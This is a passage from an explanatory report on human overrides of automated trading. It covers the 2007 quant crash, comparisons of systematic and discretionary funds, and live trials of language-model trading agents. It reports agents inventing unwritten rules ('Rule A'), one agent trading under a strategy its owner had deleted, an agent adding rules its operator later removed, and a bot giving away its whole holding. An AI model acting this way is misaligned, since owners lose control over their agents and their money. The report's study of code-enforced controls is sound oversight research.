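Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund or trading desk sold its portfolio in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. Other funds held many of the same shares because they had built their models from the same historical data. The sales moved prices against these funds, which then cut their own positions and moved prices further. The S&P 500 rose on both Tuesday and Wednesday, so the wider market showed little sign of trouble. The price moves largely reversed on Friday, which suggests that the selling had little to do with what the shares were worth.

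The daily figures show what it would have cost to get out. The next table adds up the leveraged returns from Tuesday to Friday as a share of the fund's starting capital, excluding the cost of the sales themselves.

| What the fund did | Result, Tuesday to Friday |
|---|---|
| Kept all its positions | −3.7% |
| Sold everything at Tuesday's close | −4.6% |
| Sold half at Wednesday's close | −9.9% |
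| Sold everything at Wednesday's close | −16.0% |
| Sold everything at Thursday's close | −27.4% |

A fund that sold on Tuesday would have ended less than one percentage point behind a fund that held on, and would have avoided a further fall of nearly 23 points before Friday. But Tuesday's loss did not look alarming. A loss of that size would happen by chance once or twice a year, judging by the strategy's 2006 record and assuming its returns followed a bell curve. By Wednesday evening the loss was plainly abnormal. Khandani and Lo think most of the affected funds cut their positions before Thursday's opening, a response they call "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous".

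Khandani and Lo (2011) re-examined the episode in a second paper, using transactions data. In their simulations, the main burst of selling ran from the opening until 1 p.m. on Monday 6 August, after a shorter one on 1 August. If that timing is right, the trouble began before the simulated strategy's first large loss, so someone who watched only the daily results would have found out late.

Funds could hold on only if their lenders allowed it. Some of those that sold had probably exceeded their borrowing limits, and others may have followed stop-loss policies written long before. The researchers could not tell forced sales from voluntary ones, and a program that sold everything after a 15% loss would have done the same damage as a frightened manager. The episode is therefore better evidence about the cost of selling late than about human judgement.

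The rebound also doesn't show that holding on is generally right. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that traded mainly on price differences between bonds, suffered extreme losses after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998. Lenders demanded more collateral, the fund had to sell, and the sales caused further losses until it collapsed. A manager on the second day of a fall can't easily tell a temporary shortage of buyers from the start of a collapse.

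Knowing how many other funds held the same positions would have helped in 2007. The funds' risk models relied on past price movements, which contained no example of so many similar funds selling together. Goldman Sachs's finance chief described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", which are so unlikely under the usual statistics that those statistics must have been wrong. A person could have recognised that the model no longer described the market, but would still have had to guess whether to sell.

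### Funds run by rules and funds run by people

Comparing many funds over many years tests human judgement more broadly than studying one bad week. Discretionary managers make daily investment decisions themselves, perhaps with help from models, while systematic managers leave those decisions to a program's rules.

*Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compared systematic and discretionary funds using a database of more than 9,000 hedge funds from June 1996 to December 2014. It classified a fund as systematic if its description contained words such as "algorithm", "model" or "statistical", and as discretionary otherwise. The database includes funds that had closed, since leaving them out would inflate the averages. Equity funds trade mainly shares, while macro funds bet on wider movements in currencies, interest rates and other markets.

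The researchers then separated each group's returns into a part that an investor could have earned from well-known sources of risk and a part left over:

return = α + Σ βᵢ × factorᵢ + ε

The factors include the returns on shares, bonds and corporate credit, and on standard strategies such as buying recent winners. Each β measures how strongly the funds' returns move with a factor. The constant α (alpha) is the average return the factors do not explain, and ε is the remaining variation. The appraisal ratio is alpha divided by the volatility of ε.

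| Group of funds | Average yearly return above short-term interest rates | Alpha | Appraisal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 5.01% | 4.85% | 0.44 |
| Discretionary macro | 2.86% | 1.57% | 0.31 |
| Systematic equity | 2.88% | 1.11% | 0.35 |
| Discretionary equity | 4.09% | 1.22% | 0.25 |

The 3.28-percentage-point gap in alpha between the macro groups is only 1.66 times its standard error, below the usual threshold of about two for statistical significance. Systematic macro funds also took more risk. Among equity funds, the difference in alpha was close to zero. Harvey and colleagues concluded that the two styles had performed similarly after these adjustments. All four authors had worked for or advised Man Group, which runs systematic funds, although their result does not clearly favor either style.

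Chuang and Kuan (2025), in *Classifying Hedge Fund Strategies with Large Language Models*, used the same database and a language model to classify 5,034 funds from 1994 to 2015 as discretionary or systematic. Systematic funds had higher alphas on average, including in all four types of equity fund they examined. Between 10% and 20% of the funds in each group had a statistically significant positive alpha. But the sample included only funds with at least 36 consecutive months of returns, which excludes those that failed quickly. If discretionary and systematic funds fail early at different rates, this could create or hide a difference in average alpha.

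Human judgement may help more in unusual conditions. Simona Abis's working paper, *Man vs. Machine: Quantitative and Discretionary Equity Management*, studied US equity mutual funds. According to CFA Institute's *Bridging the Fundamental–Quant Divide* (2022), quantitative funds did better outside recessions and discretionary funds did better during them. This fits the idea that models do poorly when conditions differ from those in their data. However, the sample covered 2000 to 2017, which included only two US recessions.

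### Why these comparisons do not measure overrides

Comparing the returns of quantitative and fundamental funds does not isolate the value of human overrides, because the funds differ in much more than whether a person can step in. Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Quantitative and Fundamental Investment Styles*, found that quantitative accounts hold more diversified portfolios and assets that are easier to trade. Those differences could produce a gap in returns even if nobody ever overrode a program.

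The labels also understate how much people intervene. According to CFA Institute's article, few quantitative strategies run entirely by computer from day to day, and people often override or update the models. Its author, whose company sells analysis of managers' decisions, adds that quantitative firms rarely test those decisions as thoroughly as they test the models. Discretionary managers also use plenty of models. Harvey and colleagues found the word "quant" more often in the descriptions of discretionary funds than in those of systematic ones.

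A firm could measure the value of its overrides by recording what the program would have done each time. If a manager vetoes a purchase and the share then falls by 3%, the veto saved 3% of the order's value. If the share rises instead, the veto cost the firm the gain it missed. Averaging these results separates the manager's contribution from the program's, as long as the firm also counts the times the manager considered a veto and decided against it.

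A record of vetoes has to be long before it can show whether they help, and a single veto, however successful, is weak evidence. Suppose vetoes add 0.3% per trade on average, with a standard deviation of 4%. The average has to be about two standard errors above zero before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, which takes (2 × 4 / 0.3)², or about 711 vetoes. A manager who vetoes one trade a week would need nearly 14 years, by which time both the program and the manager may have changed.

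Some indirect evidence favours the managers. Altimetry's *AI Isn't Ready to Manage Your Portfolio*, an investment newsletter, describes a Harvard-led study of mutual funds from 1990 to 2023. A model correctly predicted about 71% of the funds' trading decisions, and the remaining 29% were more closely associated with outperformance. Managers may have known something in those cases that was missing from the model. But they were making their own decisions rather than reviewing a program's, and their unusual decisions may differ from decisions to overrule a machine.

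Evidence from outside trading is less favourable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews research on people who receive advice from an algorithm and make the final decision. They often discounted accurate advice and followed inaccurate advice, and they typically misjudged when to depart from it. The review also warns that automating part of a job can weaken the skills needed for the rest. A trader who rarely has to intervene may therefore be poorly prepared to do so. The comparison is imperfect, because traders' profits and losses give them quicker and clearer feedback than many officials get.

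### Fear, late news and facts the program lacks

The case against overrides is clearest when a person reacts to news that the price already reflects. Suppose a program holds 10,000 shares at $50. The company issues a profit warning at 10:00, and the price falls to $46 within seconds. The manager reads the warning at 10:10 and sells. The fund has already lost $40,000, which the sale does not recover. Selling helps only if the price would fall further, and the warning gives the manager no advantage in predicting that, because the people buying at $46 have read it too.

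Fear also biases the timing of interventions, because managers feel the most pressure to intervene after a large loss, when prices may already be too low and other funds are selling for the same reason. In August 2007 that pressure was strongest on Wednesday and Thursday, just before the rebound. A manager who intervenes after losses and lets the program run again only after gains will tend to miss recoveries, even if the program makes money over the whole period.

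The argument for overrides is strongest when the program's data are wrong. If a company splits each share into two, the price drops from $50 to $25 overnight, but shareholders lose nothing because they now have twice as many shares. If the data feed doesn't adjust for the split, the program will process the change as a 50% crash, and a program that buys shares that have fallen may send a very large order. A manager who knows about the split can recognize the error and stop the program without having to forecast the price.

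A person may also know of a danger that has never appeared in the data. Suppose a central bank has held its currency at a fixed rate for ten years, so the currency usually moves only 0.1% a day. A program set to gain or lose $10,000 on an ordinary day will hold $10 million of the currency, which is the entire capital of the fund in the earlier examples. If the bank gives up the fixed rate and the currency falls by 10%, the fund loses $1 million. A manager who knows that the bank is running out of reserves can't predict when this will happen, but can see that the program's estimate of risk is far too low.

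According to the theoretical study *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022), human adjustments can improve an algorithm's forecasts when the algorithm is deficient or the person has important knowledge it lacks. The paper also cites research on predicting surgery times, which suggested feeding people's adjustments into the algorithm instead of replacing its forecast with theirs. Their knowledge can then improve the result even when they forecast less accurately than the algorithm.

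A trading firm could do something similar with the fixed currency. The manager could cap the position at $1 million, which would limit the loss from a 10% fall to $100,000, and let the program trade within the cap. Setting the cap in advance also means the manager doesn't have to decide during a panic. If the manager writes down the reason for the cap and a review date, the firm can later check whether the fact behind it was true and whether the program already had that information.

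## Language-model trading agents in live operation

A language-model trading agent is slow enough for a person to approve every order, but most agents in public trials have traded without this check. Since October 2025, several companies and researchers have let such agents trade at live market prices, some with real money, and most have made losses. The trials were generally too short to measure skill, but they produced detailed records of how the agents chose and sized trades, and how they went wrong.

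### One trade from prompt to exit

A language model acts only when another program calls it. That program runs on a schedule, such as every five minutes, or when a set event occurs, such as a price crossing a level. It gathers prices, the account balance and the owner's instructions and puts them into a prompt, the text that the model reads. The model replies with a tool call, a request in a fixed format to buy, sell or do nothing. Ordinary code checks the request and sends any valid order to the exchange. Each call uses a new prompt, and the model has no memory of earlier decisions beyond what that prompt contains.

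Nof1, the startup that runs the trading contest Alpha Arena, gives a complete example in its technical post *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. On 19 October 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an account worth $10,259. Its prompt listed recent prices and technical indicators for six cryptocurrencies, but no news. The model placed an order to buy 0.62 bitcoins with 20-to-1 leverage. Its exit plan was to sell at $111,000 for a profit or $106,361 for a loss, or earlier if a momentum indicator fell below 40. The order filled at $108,026, for a position worth about $67,000, or 6.5 times the account.

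Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, the program called the model 443 times, and it returned "hold" each time. The price then crossed $111,000, the upper exit price the model had set, and a fixed rule automatically closed the position for a profit of about $1,840 before fees. At the lower exit price, which the model had also set, the loss would have been about $1,030, a tenth of the account.

Code that checks a model's tool calls can enforce limits that the model can't override. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, describe the checks in DX Terminal Pro, a trading event in which people gave agents real cryptocurrency. Code rejected any order that exceeded the owner's maximum trade size, involved a token not on the permitted list or might fill too far from the quoted price. The agent's side of the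 system could trade but could not withdraw funds or change the owner's settings. The owner's preferred trade size was only guidance in the prompt.

### How an agent differs from a fixed rule

A fixed rule such as "buy when the price is 5% below its 20-day average" always produces the same order from the same data, but a language model may not. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) tested this in a later paper, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, by giving models the same recorded market situations three times and requiring them to pick a trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of coin or direction in 35% of cases, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. The changes cost nothing on average, because the models' picks were about as good as random ones.

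Small changes in wording can also alter an agent's behaviour. While testing DX Terminal Pro, the team moved a sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, and the share of decisions that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. In another version, the prompt suggested how often agents should hold off trading, and the model treated these rough figures as targets. Agents on the highest activity setting then traded less than agents on the middle one. In early tests, 57% of decisions to sell cited rules that nobody had written, such as "Rule A". The team cut this to 3% by removing legal-sounding language and telling the model that its past decisions were not precedents.

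Nof1 had similar trouble with its early prompts, which listed prices from newest to oldest. Several models read them in the opposite order even though the prompt explained it, which made falling prices look like rising ones. Under ESMA's guidance, even moving one sentence in a prompt could count as a material change.

### Two fleets from one company

Barton and colleagues' later paper, published in September 2026, covers DX Terminal Pro and its successor, DXAP. In both, owners set five sliders for qualities such as risk and trading frequency, and could also describe a strategy in their own words.

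| | DX Terminal Pro | DXAP |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 26 February to 18 March 2026 | 8 June to 15 August 2026 |
| Agents | 3,505, each with its own vault (an account on a blockchain) | 500 to 599 in total, about 100 active at a time |
| Traded | 12 memecoins, tokens based on jokes or internet culture | About 100 perpetual futures |
| Money | Real ether | Mostly paper accounts, with $10,000 of pretend money and live prices |
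| Model | One Qwen model | Mostly one newer Qwen model |
| Fee per trade | 2.3% | 0.045% to 0.145% |

The researchers work for DX Research Group (DXRG), which built and ran both platforms, and they relied largely on the company's internal logs. They report heavy losses and three results they had to retract, which makes the paper seem less promotional. But their main conclusion, that the system around a model matters more than the model, suits a company that builds such systems.

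The median DX Terminal Pro vault ended with about 49% of its starting value, and only 16.2% of vaults made a profit. Fees alone could have caused much of the loss, since a vault that bought and sold with its whole balance 15 times would have lost half of it even if prices had never moved. DXRG had also designed the event to eliminate the weakest tokens one by one until a single token remained. The returns are therefore a poor guide to how agents would do in an ordinary market.

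The event showed agents crowding into one token with real money, as they have in simulations. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within an hour. The agents could not communicate, but each purchase raised the price and trading volume that the other agents saw in their prompts. They also shared one model and similar prompts, and the researchers could not separate these causes. The agents sold in waves too. In the largest wave, 438 agents sold the same token, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales.

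### Settings, displayed lists and strategy text

DXAP agents could trade about 100 contracts, but their prompts highlighted only nine: the three biggest risers, the three biggest fallers and the three most heavily traded. Agents opened 46.5% of their positions in highlighted contracts, compared with the 8.9% expected from random choice.

The highlighted contracts might have been better choices, so the researchers compared the third-biggest riser, which the prompt displayed, with the fourth-biggest, which it did not. Market conditions were much the same for both, yet agents chose the third 1.75 times as often. This is the paper's strongest evidence of cause and effect, and it means that whoever chooses what the prompt displays has a large influence on what the agents buy. That influence did not help the agents, because the contracts they bought after a fast rise had gained about 1.4% over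 the previous four hours but on average gained nothing over the next four.

The sliders also had clear effects. In DXAP, each step up the five-point risk slider raised leverage by about 0.4. The researchers conclude that settings and displays determine behaviour more than strategy text does, but their results only partly support this. When owners named a specific leverage in their text, agents followed it closely. DXAP agents also often traded more than the frequency slider called for because the text demanded it. In DX Terminal Pro, the slider influenced trading frequency more than the text did. Specific instructions seem to work whether given by slider or in text, while vague ones have little effect.

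DX Terminal Pro owners who specified exit conditions or changes to settings were 4.2 times as likely to make a profit as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. Owners were not randomly assigned to these groups, and those who specified exit conditions may have known more about trading.

Agents sometimes kept acting on instructions that their owners had deleted. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a deleted strategy, and it was still citing that strategy three weeks later. An owner who changes an agent's instructions therefore needs to check the next few trades to see whether the change has taken effect.

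### The same leverage in calm and volatile markets

The fund in the opening example held less of a stock when its price was more volatile, but DXAP agents made no such adjustment. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how volatile the price had been before the trade, and median leverage was 5.0 in every group.

| Volatility before the trade | Typical hourly move | Median leverage | Median position | Liquidated | Median return |
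|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest sixth | 0.31% | 5.0 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| Most volatile sixth | 1.75% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

If hourly moves are independent, a typical daily move is about 4.9 times as large as a typical hourly one, or 1.5% for the calmest group and 8.6% for the most volatile. With leverage of 5, the owner would gain or lose about 7.5% of the collateral on a typical day in a calm contract and 43% in a volatile one. Equal risk would have required the agents to hold less than a fifth as much of the volatile contract as of the calm one, but they held more.

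Only 205 of the 6,400 positions ended in liquidation, but they made up 74% of gross losses. Of the 205, 128 (62%) belonged to agents that followed price momentum and had their trading frequency set to the maximum. These agents held about 11% of all positions, so roughly 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with about 1.4% of the rest. Momentum agents with lower frequency settings had 411 positions and no liquidations.

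Turning the slider down might not have saved those accounts, since owners who chose the maximum may also have written riskier instructions. But the platform knew both settings before the agents traded, so it could have given this group a lower leverage limit.

The team also tried to make agents more careful by having them calculate the distance to liquidation, meaning how far the price could move against them before the exchange closed the position. Agents stated this distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but their positions were the same size as when they did not. Liquidation followed 5.8% of the time when they stated it and 1.2% of the time when they did not. The researchers suspect that agents did the calculation mainly when they were already planning an aggressive trade, so it probably did not cause the extra liquidations.

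A fixed exit rule looked more promising. The researchers estimated that putting an automatic stop-loss at 2% and a profit target at 4% on every position would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position, mostly because fewer positions would have ended in liquidation. None of the 16 exit rules they tried would have made the fleet profitable. Fixed exits also depend on working software. In one 48-hour period, an error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders.

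DXAP's simulated trading was easier than real trading. It filled every paper order at the current price regardless of size, left out the regular payments between buyers and sellers of perpetual futures, and liquidated positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have. With real money, more positions would probably have been liquidated, and liquidations would probably have happened sooner.

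### Agents against retail traders

Over four days in August, DXAP agents made money on 41% of their 353 completed trades, while a sample of private traders on the same exchange made money on 50%. Allowing for the tendency of trades made on the same day to win or lose together, the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a real difference. Treating the trades as independent would put the gap at more than three standard errors, but the researchers warn that doing so makes their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow.

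The gap was wider in the weekly figures, with only 15% of the active agents in profit for the week, against 53% of the private traders. The private traders came from the exchange's leaderboard, so they may have been better than average, but most of the agents had the advantage of paper trading. The whole fleet lost about $217,000 from 8 June to 26 July, mostly in pretend money, and would still have lost about $148,000 without fees.

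### AllPath: one agent, with and without approval

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a single agent in much more detail. The agent is a personal system for trading US shares and options, operated by the paper's first author. It trades on a paper-trading account and keeps separate records of the operator's real holdings, for which it can only make suggestions. Ordinary code watches prices and applies written rules, so the language model does not decide each trade. Every night the model reviews the day and may propose changes to those rules.

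The operator first approved or vetoed each proposal from the nightly review, then let the system apply them automatically.

| | Human approval | Automatic revision |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 11 to 27 August 2026 | 27 August to 2 October 2026 |
| Revisions proposed | 6 | 56 |
| Applied | 4 | 56 |
| Vetoed by the operator | 2 | Not applicable |
| Rejected by code | 0 | 0 |
| Time to a decision | Median of 8.8 hours | About 2 minutes |

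The code approved every revision, but it could not assess whether a new rule made financial sense, so its approval rate is not evidence that the revisions were good. It checked that the strategy file had not changed since the proposal, that the version number had gone up, and that the agent was not giving itself more authority or switching a strategy on or off.

Both vetoes concerned that kind of judgement. Chip stocks had risen well above the agent's planned purchase prices, and it proposed buying closer to the current price. The operator thought the rally would reverse and preferred to wait. Zhang doesn't report the account's returns, so we can't tell whether the vetoes saved money.

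One of the approved revisions fixed a human-readable rule that had never worked. The rule was meant to stop the strategy for the chip company Nvidia from buying more once the account's holding reached 12%, and it gave the limit as 12. The program measured holdings as fractions, so 12 meant 1,200%, which no holding could reach. The agent found the error in its nightly review.

During the automatic period the agent added 19 rules, and the operator later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. Four of the 11 were the same rule, which the agent had added to four strategies on one night, so there were fewer than 11 separate disagreements. The operator may also have removed some rules while reorganising a strategy. Even so, the operator was still reviewing the agent's work, but about a week after the rules had taken effect.

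The most serious fault left four strategies without working stop-losses for days. The program monitored only strategies marked "active", and these were still marked "draft", so a price crash would not have triggered a sale. Every screen displayed them as normal. The operator eventually noticed and added a permanent "not monitored" label to any strategy in that state.

Zhang lists 20 faults. Reviews found 13 before the code went live, and six appeared in operation. In one of these six, the broker's system replied to option orders with a success message but no order number, because the market was closed. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted and used up five one-time rules on trades that never happened. The operator found the error by reading the journal. Regular reconciliation with the broker's records should have exposed it sooner.

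The two periods had different market conditions, and the operator risked no real money on the paper account. An emergency brake that would have restored human approval after a large drawdown was never used. AllPath's record is therefore more useful for showing how an agent can fail than for testing whether human approval improves results.

### Alpha Arena and other live contests

Alpha Arena's first season ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Six models each traded perpetual futures with $10,000 of real money and no human intervention. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four finished with between $4,126 and $5,799. Together the six lost about 30% of their capital.

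Nof1 later ran four two-week contests in US technology shares. According to a Bloomberg story carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026), the eight models lost about a third of their combined capital, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best result, making 158 trades in its contest, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt.

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on prediction markets, where contracts pay out if a stated event happens. Code limited each position to 15% of the account and prevented borrowing. People monitored the system but did not choose the trades. On the exchange Kalshi, all six models lost between 16.0% and 30.8% over 57 days. On Polymarket, where they could search for their own markets and traded for only the last month, they lost an average of 1.1%. The amount of research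 a model did was unrelated to its results.

| Contest | Length | Capital | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, crypto | 16 days | 6 models, $10,000 each | Two gained 5% and 22%; four lost 42% to 59% |
| Alpha Arena, US technology shares | 2 weeks | 8 models, $10,000 in each of four contests | 6 of 32 results profitable |
| Prediction Arena, Kalshi | 57 days | 6 models, $10,000 each | All lost, by 16.0% to 30.8% |

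Other live tests have used simulated money. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a contest in US shares that began in November 2025, with hourly trading and $10,000 per agent. It reports that models with strong financial knowledge often struggled to trade well. *LiveMACE* (2026) ran five models for about 30 days and scored them on use of tools and memory, compliance with rules and collaboration with other agents. A different model came first on each measure, so a single overall ranking of trading models is hard to defend.

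### What a few weeks of trading can show

Suppose an agent is skilled enough to earn an average of 20% a year more than cash, with a yearly volatility of 20%, which would be an excellent record for a fund. Over 16 days, its expected gain is about 0.9%, but luck typically moves the result by about 4.2% in either direction. The agent would have to trade for four years before its expected gain reached two standard errors.

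About nine days into Alpha Arena's first season, two models had more than doubled their money. In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) simulated random trading in the same coins with similar leverage, and about 10% of the simulated traders did as well as the leader. With six independent random traders, the chance that at least one would do that well is about 47%. Prices soon turned, and most of the gains disappeared.

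Even identical agents can get different results by chance. Barton and colleagues ran groups of agents on the same prompt template, and the results differed by about $3,500. When they shifted an agent's schedule by 15 minutes, one result changed from a loss of $88 to a gain of $21.

A profit may also come from the market rather than from the agent's choices. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) tested ten models on past Chinese share prices, hiding details that could let them recognise the period. The general market and common investment styles explained most of the agents' returns. One model had a stock-picking result near zero, and the other nine had negative ones.

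Short trials are better at showing an agent's habits, because the agent makes hundreds of decisions in a few weeks. Nof1 found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely bet on falling prices, and that Qwen 3 took the largest positions and reported the most confidence without getting correspondingly better results. Frequent trading also causes losses more reliably than bad luck does, because an agent pays fees whether or not its forecasts are right. In Nof1's early tests, fees affected the results more than anything else did.

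These contests mostly used models that their makers have since replaced, and gave them little of the data and few of the tools that a professional firm has. ThinkAdvisor quotes Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, saying that language models "can't really make money by themselves" without elaborate supporting systems. The same story cites the investor Alexander Izydorczyk, who expects anyone with a profitable agent to keep quiet about it. Public losses are therefore only weak evidence about what private firms have achieved.

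### Agents in customers' accounts

Private investors can now run such agents through ordinary brokers. On 27 May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents to a separate account, at first only for shares (Robinhood, 2026). The agent can use only the money in that account. The customer is notified of every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. Coinbase for Agents, which followed in June, also uses a separate account, according to SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026). The German broker Scalable Capital has since opened its platform to AI assistants, according to The News International.

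The separate account protects the customer better than the notification and disconnect button do, because it caps the loss even if the customer doesn't respond in time. Robinhood warns that agents may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". It also says that it does not supervise or audit them and that the customer bears all the risk.

Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compared the disclosures of Robinhood, Coinbase, Public, SoFi and Webull, and found that all five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. The US scheme that protects brokerage customers covers assets that go missing when a broker fails, but not losses from an agent's mistakes.

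The best-documented costly error so far involved a payment rather than a trade, and the money belonged to the agent's creator. In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave a bot called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with about $50,000 of cryptocurrency. The bot also received a large holding of a memecoin named after it. Pash recounts in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* that the bot began regularly sending a few hundred dollars' worth of the coin to people who begged for money online.

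On 22 February the bot tried to send one of them about 52,439 coins but sent 52,439,283, its entire holding. According to ChainCatcher, Pash traced the error to a software fault that had forced the bot to restart. The bot recovered its personality from its logs but not the state of its wallet, and it treated its entire holding as a small sum it could give away. Others suspected a misplaced decimal point, because the amount was almost exactly 1,000 times too large.

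The bot put the loss at a quarter of a million dollars in a post quoted by ForkLog. The OECD's incident database entry, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), gives $441,000. Both figures may differ from what the coins would have fetched, because selling so many at once would have pushed down the price.

According to Finder, Pash had instructed the bot to "make no mistakes". A limit of $1,000 per transfer, enforced by code outside the model, would have stopped the payment whichever explanation is right. Blockchain transfers are irreversible, so the check had to happen before the coins left the wallet.

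## The record of systems left running for years

Language-model agents have traded in public for weeks or months, which is too short a time to tell skill from luck. Some older systems have traded for much longer. The developer of Tech Trader, a stock-trading program, says it has run since December 2012 with no human input or updates, but the evidence comes almost entirely from the people who run it. Other long records are better documented, but staff supervised those systems closely or may have revised them while they ran.

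### Tech Trader

One person, known by the gaming name pftq, wrote Tech Trader at age 21. According to its website, the program analyzes each share much as a human trader would and does not use the statistical methods of a quantitative fund. The site says the program has been in the market for "over 11 years", which dates the claim to about 2024, and that the developer has long since moved on to other interests.

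In late 2015 the investment arm of Autodidactic I, a San Francisco company, set up a hedge fund to trade with the program Tech Trader. According to Autodidactic I (2020), Tech Trader trades a few times a week, usually has only a handful of positions and often holds them for months. It kept about half its money in cash for most of 2020, then became fully invested shortly before the US election in November.

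Speed hardly matters for a system like this. If it forecasts that a share will gain 5% over three months, or about 410 trading hours, buying an hour late gives up about 1 basis point of that gain on average. The fund's founder, William Mok, told a trade publication that it made no difference whether the system bought in the next minute or the next hour.

Slow trading also makes an unattended system less dangerous. If it buys the wrong share, the owner can find the mistake on the broker's statement and sell the next day, usually at a modest cost. By the break-even rule for automatic stops, a person has days or weeks to investigate a loss that builds this slowly. However, the rule doesn't help with a sudden fall in something the system meant to buy. If a fifth of the fund is in one company and its share price halves overnight, the fund loses 10%, whether or not anyone is watching.

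A slow strategy can still send runaway orders if its code fails. The fund would then rely on its broker's pre-trade controls. People at the broker set and maintain those controls, so even a system its owners never touch depends on human supervision elsewhere.

### Twelve months or since 2012?

Mok's remarks appeared in Markets Media's *AI Trader 'Sets and Forgets'*, which reported that the fund had just completed 12 months of trading without human interaction. This seems inconsistent with the claim that the system had run without any since 2012. The article is undated, but it names Convergex as the fund's broker. Another broker, Cowen, bought Convergex in 2017, so the article probably appeared in late 2016 or early 2017, when the fund was a little over a year old.

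The two claims are compatible if the 12 months were the fund's first year and the program had previously traded other money. But Mok also said that in practice "we've been living it for a year" and that they had not had to do anything related to trading in that time, which could mean that people had intervened earlier. The first reading fits the dates better, but only the system's logs could show which is correct.

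Mok conceded that anyone could point to something that was not fully automated, and said, "Maybe it's 99% machine." According to the article, the fund outsourced much of its administration, used its broker's execution algorithms and had tested several types of order. Someone also had to negotiate with investors and decide when to accept their money. This is consistent with the claim that nobody chooses the shares, but "no human input" is too broad a description of the whole operation.

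A program that runs for more than a decade also needs maintenance, because companies merge, shares split and suppliers change their data formats. The fund's broker changed owners, so someone may well have had to alter the program's connection to it. Such work can leave the trading rules intact but still introduce a fault, as Knight Capital's software installation did. The developer's statement about updates would be more informative if it distinguished changes to the rules from changes to the software around them.

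It is also unclear how involved the developer still is. The website calls the fund's manager a separate group, but Preqin's *Autodidactic I Funds*, a profile in a database of investment firms, attributes the program to one of the manager's founders. A founder may no longer work on the code but could still change it after a bad year.

### Filings, returns and status in 2026

The fund's regulatory filings confirm that it existed but contain little information about its performance. They are Form D notices, which US funds file when they raise money privately. The form does not require funds to report their returns or provide audited accounts.

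In August 2018 Tech Trader Fund (2018) filed a notice for a new offering, reporting no sales yet and declining to disclose the fund's size. The offering used a rule that lets private funds advertise, and Autodidactic I's *The Tech Trader Fund* (2018) announced the fund publicly later that month. The sales figure of zero covers only the new offering, so it neither contradicts nor supports the $20 million of assets that Markets Media had reported earlier.

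The latest known filing is an amended notice from August 2021, in which Tech Trader Offshore Fund (2021), a related fund in the British Virgin Islands, reported $200,000 in sales to one investor. Preqin's undated profile lists four of the manager's funds as active, two of which invest in cryptocurrency, but does not show their assets. There is no clear public confirmation that Tech Trader was still trading in late 2026.

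The only published single-year return is a gain of "over 25%" for 2020 up to the start of December, which Autodidactic I described as an unaudited estimate after fees. The S&P 500 had risen by about 13% by then, before dividends. A fund with a handful of shares can easily beat the market by 12 percentage points through luck. If each of five shares independently differs from the market's return by 30 points in a typical year, an equal mix of them differs by about 13.

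Autodidactic I contrasted that gain with the losses of quantitative funds that had adjusted their models by hand after the March 2020 crash and then missed the recovery. As in August 2007, leaving a system alone would have paid off because prices rebounded. But the company chose to publicise a good year, and its results in other years might be quite different.

Better evidence would be easy to produce. Audited broker statements would establish the returns. To show that the code had not changed, the developer could have published its cryptographic hash in 2012. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. An auditor could recalculate it today and compare the two. Tech Trader also posts automatically on Twitter, and posts made at the time of each trade would prove that nobody chose the trades in hindsight, though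 not that a program chose them.

### Next Alpha and other automated funds

Next Alpha, a New York hedge fund, used software to judge the mood about each share from news, analysts' reports and social media. Its founder, John Flowers, told Kahn (2020, *Can an A.I. hedge fund beat the market?*) that the system analysed the data, chose the trades and placed them without human control. Flowers and his partners began with $1 million of their own money in 2017 and lost all of it in about six months.

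They kept working on the system, which made about 60% in 2018, according to Flowers. The hedge fund opened in January 2019 and had about $30 million by August 2020. It returned 40% between April 2019 and April 2020, while the S&P 500 lost 4.9%.

These figures also come from the operator, and the fund's record starts after the total loss. Someone who had invested at the beginning would have lost everything before the fund earned the 60%. Next Alpha was autonomous in the sense that nobody approved its orders, but people worked on it between the failure and the success, so its record partly reflects their repairs.

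Aric Whitewood, chief executive of XAI Asset Management, told the newsletter AI Street (2025) that the firm's system updates its own parameters as new data arrive. Staff may adjust it slightly after a year or two. XAI reported returns of 38.6% in 2022, 0.2% in 2023 and 16.3% in 2024, before fees. Because the system keeps changing, a long record is less useful for predicting how the current version will act.

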